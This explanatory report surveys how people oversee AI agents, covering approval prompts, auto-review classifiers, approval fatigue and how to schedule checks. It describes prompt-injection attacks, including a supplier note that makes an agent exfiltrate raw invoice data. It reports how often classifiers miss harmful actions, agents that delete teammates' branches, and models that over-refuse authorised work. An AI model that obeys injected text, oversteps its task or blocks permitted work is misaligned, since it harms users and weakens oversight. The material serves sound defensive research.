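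OpenAI's safety tests used mostly artificial cases because dangerous actions are rare in its real traffic. Auto-review refused 90.3% of overreach cases and 99.3% of prompt injections meant to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The refusal rate for injections fell to 90.2% when the test also included those that deleted or altered data, though OpenAI considered most of the additional misses too minor to block. These rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's because each company wrote its own tests.

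Auto-review also approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. Some users may have approved requests without reading them, so the 0.9% it didn't approve are not necessarily false alarms.

Trajectory Labs tested both products against prompt injection in a study that Anthropic commissioned. It tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The difference came largely from the underlying models. Without permission checks, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifier in Claude Code had very little to stop, while Auto-review prevented about two thirds of the attacks on Codex that would otherwise have succeeded. The testers replaced each company's browser tool with a common one, and OpenAI has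 since released a new version of Auto-review.

Both companies use other controls alongside a model judge. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex inside a sandbox. The network policy lets the agent reach expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### Predicting what a user would allow

A judge with access only to the current session has little evidence of what a particular user wants. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues tried to learn this from people's earlier choices. Their study, which Wang and colleagues cite, reported 85.1% accuracy.

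Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people in the United States and discarded two invalid responses. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about whether it could share their data to complete a task. They could allow or refuse sharing, either permanently or just once. In a quarter of the questions, the assistant also requested data the task did not need.

The prediction system combined two methods. A language model used examples of a person's earlier decisions to predict how that person would answer a new request, while collaborative filtering used the decisions of people with similar preferences. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system made only high-confidence predictions, which left some requests undecided. With no history for the user, accuracy was 66.9%, and the user's answers to one to four earlier queries improved it by 10.8%.

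A system that matches a user's choices does not necessarily protect the user, because it can learn the user's mistakes. Nine in ten participants shared data unnecessarily in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw, and none gave appropriate permissions every time. They were more careful with sensitive information, often withholding a passport or a child's name even when the task required it. The study also covered only data sharing in imagined situations, so it provides little evidence on whether a system could predict consent to delete files or spend money.

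Software can instead predict which permissions a task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested this approach with two models. RoBERTa-large, a small language model, withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, so those tasks would fail. Claude Haiku did so in 11%, but it granted more risky permissions that the tasks did not need.

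### High-stakes actions

The companies that make this case also raise the strongest objection to it. Anthropic says auto mode is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. It considers the 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip every check, but arguably worse for those who review each action carefully. Trębacz and colleagues likewise warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security.

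Data-flow rules give firmer guarantees, but only against attackers. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules cannot prevent mistakes by a model that misunderstands its task, so they can replace human approval for security purposes but not in general. In the coding session, the developer herself asked for the branches to be cleaned up, so a rule that checked only whether the instruction was trustworthy would have allowed the deletion.

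As a rough calculation, suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful, the classifier misses 17% of harmful actions, and a careful reviewer catches half of those misses. The reviewer would prevent about one harmful action per 11,800 checks, since 1 ÷ (0.001 × 0.17 × 0.5) ≈ 11,800. At ten seconds a check, that is about 33 hours of work, which would be unreasonable for protecting a scratch file but might be worthwhile for a production database.

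The result depends heavily on the reviewer. In Anthropic's comparison, the paid testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. At that rate, preventing one harmful action would take more than 300 hours. But the testers had none of their own work at risk, so people guarding a live system might do better.

Some users of auto mode already check only particular kinds of work themselves. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed employees at three of Anthropic's customers. An engineer at the software company Gusto uses auto mode for most tasks but verifies each tool call himself when a session touches production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Anthropic chose to publish these accounts, so they do not show how common such habits are.

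## The case for fewer and better-placed human checks

The Gusto engineer who verifies tool calls only when they could affect production saves his attention for the work where a mistake would do the most harm. Some researchers think oversight of agents should generally work this way. They agree with defenders of approval that certain decisions need a person, but think step-by-step approval uses that person's judgment badly. They want people to make fewer decisions, with better information, and early enough to change the outcome.

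### How oversight can wear down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents give the people who oversee them too little support, and that long use erodes the skills oversight requires.

The person overseeing an agent is usually also its user. While doing her own work, she has to grant permissions, check the agent's choices and anticipate each step's possible consequences. To do this, she would need to follow the agent's plans, tool calls and reasoning, which appear faster than she can read them. Mitchell and colleagues complain that developers judge agents largely by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat oversight as a separate matter.

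Over time, a user who hands over the demanding parts of her work also gets less practice at looking for evidence and noticing when something is wrong, which Mitchell and colleagues sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". A beginner may never learn these skills.

The evidence for this second claim is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies, brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model, and users' own accounts of losing focus. This evidence makes a loss of skill plausible, but it doesn't measure whether someone who has supervised agents for a year catches fewer harmful steps than before. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for users to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already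 running. That is a reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but they may still adapt.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired user's quick approval counts as a success. Training could then favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would encourage more quick approvals.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discussed process plants and aircraft where a computer handles normal operation and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who is therefore least prepared for the hardest situations.

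Manual skill fades without use. An expert plant operator may be a beginner again after months of watching a screen, yet he has to take over when a fault makes the job harder than usual. His knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. He also lacks an up-to-date understanding of what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one, but a person responding to an alarm has to act without that preparation.

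Closer watching doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display where little happened. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

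Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. Operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

The comparison with agents is imperfect. A plant operator waits for a rare fault, while someone who approves each step receives constant requests, so the half-hour limit applies better to watching an agent's log than to answering its prompts. An agent can also usually wait for a decision, unlike an aircraft in flight. Bainbridge observed that people can be impressive problem-solvers when they are not under time pressure, so a check that pauses the agent and gives the person time to understand the work avoids part of the difficulty she described.

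### Changes to products and workplaces

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of measures. Developers would build some into their products, and organisations that use agents would introduce others.

- Deliberate friction: at high-stakes moments, the reviewer records her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answers a question such as what assumption her approval rests on.
- Decision design: the agent works within stated limits and asks only about matters that need judgment. It finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together.
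- Monitoring of reviewers: the organisation looks for signs of fading attention, such as shorter reviews with an unchanged approval rate. It can also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.
- Training: people regularly do the underlying work without AI, and learn which errors to expect from it.
- Workload: reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long sessions.
- Role design: reviewers have the relevant expertise, don't benefit from approving the work and don't have output targets that reward haste.

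Several of these are impractical for a developer working alone, who wants the work finished and so cannot review it independently. Monitoring reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could use the data to judge performance.

Planted errors are also contentious because they could reduce trust in the agent. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if someone artificially raised its failure rate. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on airport baggage screening, where software inserts images of threats into X-ray scans to test staff. But looking for threats is a screener's job, whereas an agent's user mainly wants to finish her task and may have less patience with planted errors.

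Better displays may not be enough either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned an experimental web-browsing agent's display to show users the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with the new design, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they had been with the old design. The study was small and could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy, but it gives a reason not to judge a display by how quickly or confidently people use it.

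### What experienced developers already do

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers had already moved much of their oversight away from individual steps, and they described four kinds of work.

The first was setting limits before giving the agent a task. Some people kept a list of things the agent must never delete, or a file of standing instructions. Others used the default settings. Several felt they had little real control, partly because they relied more on prompts for each task than on standing instructions.

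The developers also planned with the agent. They revised its proposals, split large jobs into pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves. It was hard to know how much to spell out. Developers assume that code should be secure and easy to maintain, but an agent may overlook these requirements unless someone mentions them.

When developers did monitor an agent live, they relied on rough cues, such as an unusually long run. The agent's stated reasons were unreliable, and attempts to correct it midway often failed. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

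Most of the discussion was about reviewing the finished work. Developers found code they had not written harder to understand, and each correction could change other parts of the program, so they had to review it all again. They reviewed more closely when more was at stake. One developer read and approved every line of serious software, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

To save time on these reviews, developers used four shortcuts:

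- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries and changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know well.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, but each can fail. A passing login test, for example, would not have revealed the deleted branches. Trust in unfamiliar areas is especially risky because developers check less where they are least able to recognise a mistake. One interviewee had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that they "looked legit".

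The interviews relied on these developers' own accounts and did not measure how many errors they missed. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave agents small tasks on production software. Their habits may not suit agents that work unattended for hours.

### Four criteria for placing a check

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue on philosophical grounds for moving oversight to before and after the agent's work. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. She gains little from delegating if she approves each reply, but if she only reviews overall patterns later, she may discover a breach of confidence after the damage is done. They propose that she set rules beforehand, including when the agent must stop and ask, then inspect the results and revise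 the rules. This depends on whether she can state in advance what matters, which Dhanorkar's interviewees found difficult.

The person also has to be able to act on what a check reveals. Passi and Singh (2026) did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and conclude in *The Oversight Fallacy* that effective oversight requires people to understand the system, see its actions, control its behaviour and intervene in time. They argue that the companies that build and deploy agents should share responsibility for making this possible.

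Four criteria help decide when an agent should stop and ask.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility as the most important property of an action, because being able to undo an error limits the harm it does. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up generated files. The agent can reasonably move an image to the trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, but permanently deleting it is harder to justify. Even a reversible action can become permanent if nobody notices the mistake in time.

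**The reach of the damage** is how many people, systems or records an error could affect, and how badly. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026), a benchmark of when agents should pause, instructs a model to proceed with internal, reversible, cost-free actions when it has good evidence for them, and to involve a person when an action is, for example, external, destructive, sensitive or costly.

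The need for a check depends partly on how clear the user's wishes are. Moving a meeting is fine if the user asked for it, but questionable if she only asked the agent to look for calendar conflicts. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents and people, has the agent ask when its confidence in the next action falls below a threshold. But a model can be confident and wrong about whether the user consented, as Anthropic's classifier was in most of the misses the company examined.

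The wording of the question also matters. Pochampally separates requests for permission from requests for a missing fact. Agents that asked a simple permission question and received a "yes" took the action 97.5% of the time. When the question also asked for information, they took the action 75% of the time, because a "yes" did not fully answer it.

When an agent's action involves a new recipient, tool or type of task, past approvals are a poor guide to whether it should be approved. The reviewer's own judgment is also less reliable, so it may be better to involve someone who knows the area.

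Reversibility and reach determine how much harm an error would do, while ambiguity and novelty make an error more likely. A check is most valuable when an error would be both likely and harmful, though the time the check takes also matters. These criteria lead to different decisions for these five actions.

| Action | Reversibility and reach | Ambiguity and novelty | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|
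| Run the project's usual tests in a sandbox | Little to undo; effects stay in the sandbox | Clear and routine | No prompt |
| Rename a function across 40 files | Easy to undo; affects one copy of the project | Usually clear and routine | Review all the changes together afterwards |
| Install a package the project has never used | Removable, but any data it has stolen is gone | The user may not have expected it; new | Confine it to a sandbox and ask before the first installation |
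| Delete a dozen branches from the team's server | Hard to undo without other copies; affects colleagues | "Old branches" is vague | Ask which branches she means, then confirm the list |
| Pay a new supplier | Often hard to recover; affects the company's money | Clear only if the user specified the payee and amount; new | Have someone compare the payment with the invoice before it goes out |

The same type of action can need different treatment depending on the circumstances. Tests can run almost any code, so running them outside a sandbox calls for more caution. A monthly payment to a known supplier might go through automatically within a fixed limit, but a person should check again if the supplier's bank details change.

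### Who decides which actions are risky

Defenders of step-by-step approval can object that sorting actions by risk is fallible. If a dangerous action is misclassified as routine, nobody reviews it before it happens.

Pochampally's results support this concern. Three computer-science students independently judged 156 short scenarios, deciding whether an agent should act, ask permission, request information or refuse. All three agreed on only 79. On the simpler question of whether the agent should act at all, their agreement score was 0.543, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Three students are a small group, but their disagreements show that careful people can differ about when an agent should act.

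Language models were also unreliable. When Pochampally showed ten models a proposed action, they chose to act in 20% to 59% of the cases in which most of the students would have paused. All ten stopped to ask less often when they carried out a task themselves than when they judged a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a model's answers about when it would ask do not reliably predict its behaviour. Models can also be too cautious. Pochampally reports that in *SteerBench-Work*, models wrongly held up authorised work far more often than they allowed unsafe work.

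One reply is to write down the sorting rules. When Pochampally gave three models explicit policies in ordinary language, they were 97.3% to 100% accurate, and every error was an unnecessary question. The cases were artificial, and the policy determined the correct answer in each, so the result doesn't show that people can write policies for every situation.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system in which software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows those on an approved list, and sends everything else, including actions nobody thought to list, to a person. An approved list that is too broad still lets harmful actions through, as with the rules that allowed every `python` command.

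Under step-by-step approval, someone facing dozens of prompts still has to decide which ones to read closely, usually within seconds and without a written rule.

Supporters of automatic limits can raise a different objection, based on Bainbridge's own argument. If an agent rarely asks for help, its user gets less practice at reviewing and knows less about the work when a request arrives. Mitchell and colleagues would respond with training, regular work without AI and better information at each check. These remedies are sensible, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found in an experiment that better-organised information does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

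### When harmless steps add up

Even accurate sorting can fail if it considers each action separately. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the tool is permitted and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would break her instruction.

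Approving every step would not reliably prevent this. The user would see the agent write a file and later send a file to the right person, and she would spot the problem only if she remembered how the two steps were connected. If she reviewed the work only at the end, the auditor would already have the data.

Hossain and colleagues propose asking the user to approve the combined consequence of the agent's steps. Their software records what the agent does and tracks which data went into each file, much as data-flow rules do. Before the agent sends the report, the screen shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and an explanation that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The user then decides whether this breaks her instruction, and she can open the records behind the explanation. Their experiment gave the design only tentative support.

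The method also depends on complete records. If the software lacks the evidence to trace a file, it reports the result as unknown instead of treating the file as safe. Hossain and colleagues don't claim that the method can account for tools it has not encountered, effects it cannot observe or restrictions the user stated ambiguously.

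## What a check costs and when it saves time

A person who checks an agent less often spends less time on checks but may spend more on repairs. Suppose an agent enters the wrong arrival date at the start of a travel booking. Someone who checks right after that step only has to correct the date, while someone who checks at the end may have to redo the hotel, flight and restaurant bookings. The best number of checks depends on how long each one takes, how often the agent makes mistakes and how much of the work after a mistake has to be redone.

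### The parts of interaction cost

Interaction cost has six parts. At every check, the person has to read what the agent has done or proposes to do, decide whether it is right, and then return to her earlier work. If something is wrong, she also has to find the step where the error began, tell the agent how to correct it, and wait while it redoes that step and the ones after it.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* measured the time people spend reading and deciding. In one condition, 34 people without software backgrounds allowed or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. They took 142.1 seconds on average, or about eight seconds per action. Another 44 people answered only ten prompts, because a language model had allowed the other eight actions. They took 120 seconds on average, or about twelve seconds per prompt. Removing 44%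 of the prompts saved only about 16% of the time, probably because the model had removed the easy ones.

A third group wrote standing rules before the assistant began. They received 10.9 prompts on average, but writing the rules also took time. The estimated saving over approving everything was 12.9 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval from a saving of 46.3 seconds to a loss of 20.6 seconds. The rules might have saved more time over a longer period, since people would write them only once.

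Finding an error can take much longer than answering a prompt. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked twelve employees of a technology company to supervise three web-browsing tasks at once. They found the agent's log wordy and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back to a task he had not checked immediately. Salerno and colleagues interviewed practitioners, several of whom skipped the agent's displayed reasoning or gave up on it because it took too much time or attention.

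An agent that saves time can still take effort to supervise. Most of the 203 developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* said that agents lightened their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding.

### What an interruption adds

If the person is doing something else while the agent works, a check also interrupts her. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, divided an interruption into preparation (bringing the work to a convenient stopping point), diversion (dealing with the interruption) and resumption (finding the way back). They logged the computer use of 27 colleagues for two weeks, and counted a task as resumed only once someone had spent more than 15 seconds on it again. They also looked at "chains of diversion", in which a person who leaves a document to answer an alert visits other programs before returning.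 An approval prompt could start the same kind of chain, in which case the eight seconds spent on the prompt would be a small part of the time lost.

Laboratory estimates of the time people need to resume a task are much smaller. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, people took about half a second longer to do a simple subtask after an interruption, and the length of the interruption made no measurable difference. A developer interrupted in the middle of debugging has more to remember, so she would probably need longer.

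Even a short interruption can cause mistakes. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, had 300 students repeat a cycle of seven small tasks in a fixed order. About every six tasks, the students had to type a few characters before continuing. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which they resumed with the wrong task, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. The students still did each chosen task as accurately as before, so they had lost their place rather than their general concentration. The effect may be weaker in office work, because a half-written document shows people where they stopped, while nothing on the students' screens did.

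According to *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts*, interrupted tasks typically take longer and contain more errors. But Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that people completed interrupted tasks in less time and equally well. They seemed to compensate by working faster, but reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. Measuring only completion time would have missed these effects.

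### How people look for an agent's errors

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing when an agent should pause for a check. The researchers began by watching eight people use three existing agents for five tasks: planning a trip, filling a shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game *Overcooked*. The participants checked every step of the first task, but checked the other four only at the end. Most of the agents the researchers reviewed also leave checking to the end.

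Seven of the eight people disliked checking only at the end. They didn't want to check everything either. One said, if he had to do that, "I'd rather do it myself".

When something went wrong, most participants followed the same four stages:

1. Confirm: compare the latest result with what they wanted.
2. Diagnose: if it looks wrong, go through the agent's steps from the beginning until they find the first error.
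3. Correct: tell the agent what to do differently.
4. Redo: wait while the agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

Unlike an approval prompt, a confirmation comes after the steps have run, so it can stop an error from spoiling later work but cannot prevent the step that caused the error.

### Calculating the best time to check

Zhou and colleagues treat where to place checks as a scheduling problem. An agent has a plan of *N* steps, and step *m* succeeds with probability pₘ. Once a step fails, every later step counts as wrong until somebody corrects the failure. The aim is to finish the task correctly in the least expected time.

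Suppose the user knows that everything up to step *i* is right, and the next check comes after step *j*. In slightly simplified notation, the expected time from then until the end of the task is:

T(i, j) = C + P · V(j) + Σ Fₘ · [Dₘ + Kₘ + Rₘ + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step *m* from i + 1 to *j*, since any of them could be the first to fail. The terms are:

- C is the time to confirm the result after step *j*.
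- P is the probability that all the steps from i + 1 to *j* succeed, which is the product of their individual probabilities.
- Fₘ is the probability that step *m* is the first to fail. It equals the probability that the steps before it succeed, multiplied by 1 − pₘ.
- Dₘ is the time to inspect the steps from i + 1 to *m*, Kₘ is the time to explain the correction, and Rₘ is the time the agent needs to redo steps *m* to *j*.
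- V(j) is the expected time still needed after step *j* if the remaining checks are in the best places. V(m − 1) is the same quantity after step m − 1, the last step known to be right when step *m* has failed.

V(i) is the smallest value of T(i, j) over all possible next checks *j*. The formula is recursive because the time from one point depends on the time from later points.

The calculation starts at the end of the task. After the last step has passed its check, nothing remains, so V(N) = 0. With one step left, the only option is to check after it. With two steps left, the next check can come after either one, and the calculation already has the values needed to compare them. It continues back to the start of the task, recording the best next check from each point. A 16-step task has 32,768 possible schedules, since a check is optional after each of the first 15 steps, but this method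 compares only 136 pairs of starting points and next checks.

If the user finds an error, the task goes back to the last good step, and she can look up the best next check from there. The agent has to recalculate the schedule only if its plan changes.

### A two-step example

Suppose a task has two steps, and each succeeds with probability *p*. Each confirmation, inspected step and redone step takes one unit of time. We can ignore the time spent explaining corrections, because the placement of checks doesn't change how many times each step fails on average before it succeeds.

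Take p = 0.9 and start with the last step. The user confirms it, which costs one unit. With probability 0.1 it is wrong, so she inspects it, the agent redoes it, and she is back where she was with one step to confirm. If V is the expected cost of this stage:

V = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + V), so 0.9V = 1.2 and V ≈ 1.33

Checking after every step means going through this stage twice, which costs about 2.67 units.

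If she checks only at the end, there are three possibilities. With probability 0.81 both steps are right and she is finished. With probability 0.1 the first step is wrong, so she inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and the whole task needs confirming again. With probability 0.09 only the second step is wrong, so she inspects two steps, the agent redoes one, and one step remains to confirm. If E is the expected cost:

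E = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + E) + 0.09 × (2 + 1 + 1.33), so 0.9E = 1.69 and E ≈ 1.88

With p = 0.5, the same reasoning gives V = 1 + 0.5 × (2 + V), so V = 4 and the total for checking every step is 8. Checking at the end gives E = 1 + 0.5 × (3 + E) + 0.25 × (3 + 4), so 0.5E = 4.25 and E = 8.5.

| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Check once at the end | 1.88 | 8.5 |
| Check after every step | 2.67 | 8 |

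The two schedules take the same time when p + p² = 1, or p ≈ 0.62. Below that, checking every step is faster.

This threshold depends on how long it takes to redo a step and to confirm one, as well as on the agent's reliability. If redoing a step took ten units instead of one, checking every step would be slightly faster than checking at the end, even at p = 0.9 (4.67 units against 4.88). If each confirmation took two units, perhaps because the user had to leave other work, checking at the end would be faster even at p = 0.5 (11.5 units against 12). Frequent checks therefore save the most time when the agent is slow and unreliable and the user is already paying attention.

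### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people from a university community. Each participant supervised a simulated agent in three domains: shopping, image editing and *Overcooked*. In each domain, they did one task with a check only at the end and another with the intermediate checks the schedule recommended. The error occurred at the same point in both tasks, and the order of tasks and check types varied between participants.

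The simulated agent's running time was fixed, so differences in its speed could not affect the comparison. To calculate the schedules, Zhou and colleagues used these values, based partly on trial runs with real agents:

| Domain | Steps | Chance that a step succeeds | Time to redo a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 20 seconds |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 10 seconds |
| *Overcooked* | 16 | 93% | 10 seconds |

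At these rates, an agent would complete only about a third of the tasks without an error.

Intermediate checks cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The time fell by 17.44% in shopping, 15.64% in *Overcooked* and 7.46% in image editing. Participants confirmed results more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider. They also spent less time on diagnosis and waited less for the agent to redo its work.

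Almost all of the benefit came from catching errors that occurred near the start, where intermediate checks cut the total time by about 29%. The checks saved about 2% when the error occurred in the middle and added 4.5% when it occurred late.

Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred to check at the end, and two had no preference. Most participants (77%) disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

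This experiment compared intermediate checks only with a single check at the end, so it doesn't show that people would finish faster or be happier with intermediate checks than with a check at every step. Zhou and colleagues examined more frequent checking only in a simulation, where they placed varying numbers of checks at random. Very few checks led to long repairs, and very many took too much time themselves. Their own schedule did slightly better than the best random one, which had the same number of checks. The number of checks thus seems to matter more than their exact positions, although the simulation relied on the same assumptions as the method it was testing.

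The 13.54% saving may also be larger than people would see in ordinary use. Every pair of tasks in the comparison contained an error, and when an agent makes no errors, intermediate checks can only add time. Participants had no other work to do while they waited in front of a page that read "Agent is working". The agent was running for about 78% of the completion time, so someone who could do something else meanwhile would benefit less from a shorter wait and lose more from each interruption.

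### What the calculation leaves out

Zhou and colleagues minimise time, so their calculation counts an error only as the time people spend finding and repairing it. This works for a shopping cart that the user can correct before paying, but not for the deletion of a dozen branches from a team's server, because the agent may be unable to redo the work on them. Zhou and colleagues suggest counting money and risk as well as time for a redo, and requiring a check for high-stakes actions however reliable the agent is. Someone would still have to decide how many minutes a lost branch is worth. The check would also have to come before the action, as it does under the criteria based on reversibility and reach.

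They also assume that the user notices every error she checks for. Their own eight participants missed the error in one in five of 40 trials. In two of those trials, the agent had booked a hotel that was arguably worse than the alternatives but not clearly wrong. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 16 of 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result even though a person was supervising. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the agent had added only two.

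*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for checks that sometimes accept wrong work. Suppose an agent is wrong 10% of the time, and a check accepts every right result and half of the wrong ones. Out of 100 results, it accepts 90 right ones and five wrong ones, so 5.3% of the accepted work is wrong. Zhou and colleagues' calculation would count all 95 as right. A second check would reduce the error rate to 2.7%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. A person who looks twice at the same misleading log may well make the same mistake both times.

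Missed errors could also distort the schedule of checks over time. Zhou and colleagues propose updating the estimate of the agent's reliability as the agent succeeds or fails. If the software counted a missed error as a success, it would raise the estimate and ask the user for fewer checks.

The calculation works poorly for malicious actions because an attacker can choose when to act and how to hide it. An agent's success rate on ordinary work doesn't measure how likely it is to encounter a poisoned web page. The calculation also treats all earlier steps as correct once the user has confirmed the latest result, but the finished program may show no sign of earlier harm, as in the `cargo build` example.

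### What more reliable agents imply

Current models do much better than the 30% to 60% benchmark success rates that Zhou and colleagues quote for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Zhao and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 mathematics problems in which each answer depended on the one before. When it solved them one at a time without a separate check, it got every problem right in 65 of 70 chains, which implies a success rate of about 99.5% per step. On chains of arithmetic with 16-digit numbers, the rate was about 95%. Reliability still depends heavily on the task, and neither test involved clicking through websites or running commands.

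The more reliable an agent is, the less often a user should check its work to save time. Zhou and colleagues calculated the fastest schedule of checks for a 16-step image-editing task at different levels of reliability. When each step succeeded no more than 70% of the time, the schedule included a check after almost every step. The number of checks fell quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final one remained. About 15% of tasks would still contain an error at that level (1 − 0.99¹⁶). Checking only at the end would be the fastest way to deal with those errors, but not necessarily the safest.

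An agent's reliability can also vary from step to step. In another simulation, four steps in the middle of the task succeeded only 75% of the time, and the best schedule placed more checks around them. Users may not guess where these weak points are. In the experiment, many thought shopping was too simple to need much checking, although agents often failed at it.

Zhao and colleagues derived a rule for longer tasks. If a check takes as much work as *c* steps and each step fails with a small probability ε, the best interval between checks is roughly √(c/ε) steps. Cutting the failure rate to a hundredth therefore lengthens the interval only about tenfold. They tested the full version of the formula with GPT-6 Astra on 16-step arithmetic tasks. For each of three values of *c*, it correctly predicted which of the intervals they tried would take the least work. An error-free program did the checking,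 so the test does not show how well the rule works when people check. The rule also assumes that the agent redoes everything since the last check, whereas Zhou and colleagues' users redo only the work from the first error onwards, which allows longer intervals.

If a check takes as long as one step, the full formula gives an optimal interval of about three steps between checks when 10% of steps fail, and about 31 when 0.1% fail. A 1,000-step task would still need about 32 checks at the lower failure rate. Only about 3% of those checks would find an error, compared with about one in four at the higher rate, so the user would have to stay attentive through a long series of checks at which nothing was wrong.

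## Whether people keep reading approval requests

People who have approved many harmless requests in a row have little reason to expect the next one to be different. They often stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. A record of approvals cannot show this directly, because it does not show whether the person read each request. Someone who approves a request within a second may have ignored it, or may have recognised a command she has checked many times before.

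### Four explanations for a quick approval

Suppose the developer in the coding session approves her fortieth prompt of the afternoon almost as soon as it appears. She may have stopped noticing prompts that look alike (habituation), or she may be tired. She may have reasonably judged that the command is probably harmless. Or she may have learned that the prompts are too unclear to be worth reading. These explanations lead to different predictions and need different remedies.

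| Explanation | What it predicts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | She approves familiar-looking prompts quickly even when rested, but slows down for one that looks different | Show fewer repeated prompts, and make dangerous ones look different |
| Tiredness | Her attention to every kind of prompt falls during a session and recovers after a break | Shorter sessions, breaks, a second reviewer |
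| Reasonable bet | She skims where harm is rare or easy to repair, and reads closely when more is at stake | Stop asking about low-risk steps, and make high stakes obvious |
| Opaque prompts | She approves quickly from the first prompt onwards, however careful she is | Show what the step will change and whether she can undo it |

Several of these can be true at once, but they need different remedies. A break won't help the developer see what a malicious package will do when she approves `cargo build`, and a clearer prompt won't help much if she no longer looks at prompts.

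Skimming approval requests is sometimes reasonable. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, and careful reading takes 30 seconds per request and catches half of the harmful ones, a developer spends about 17 hours reading for each harmful request she catches. Skimming saves her time if the typical harmful action takes an hour to repair, but not if it destroys a month's work.

However, this calculation includes only her own losses. If she saves time by approving a request without reading it, and the agent then deletes a dozen branches from the team's server, her colleagues lose their work. The calculation also depends on harmful requests arriving at a low and steady rate, which an attacker can change.

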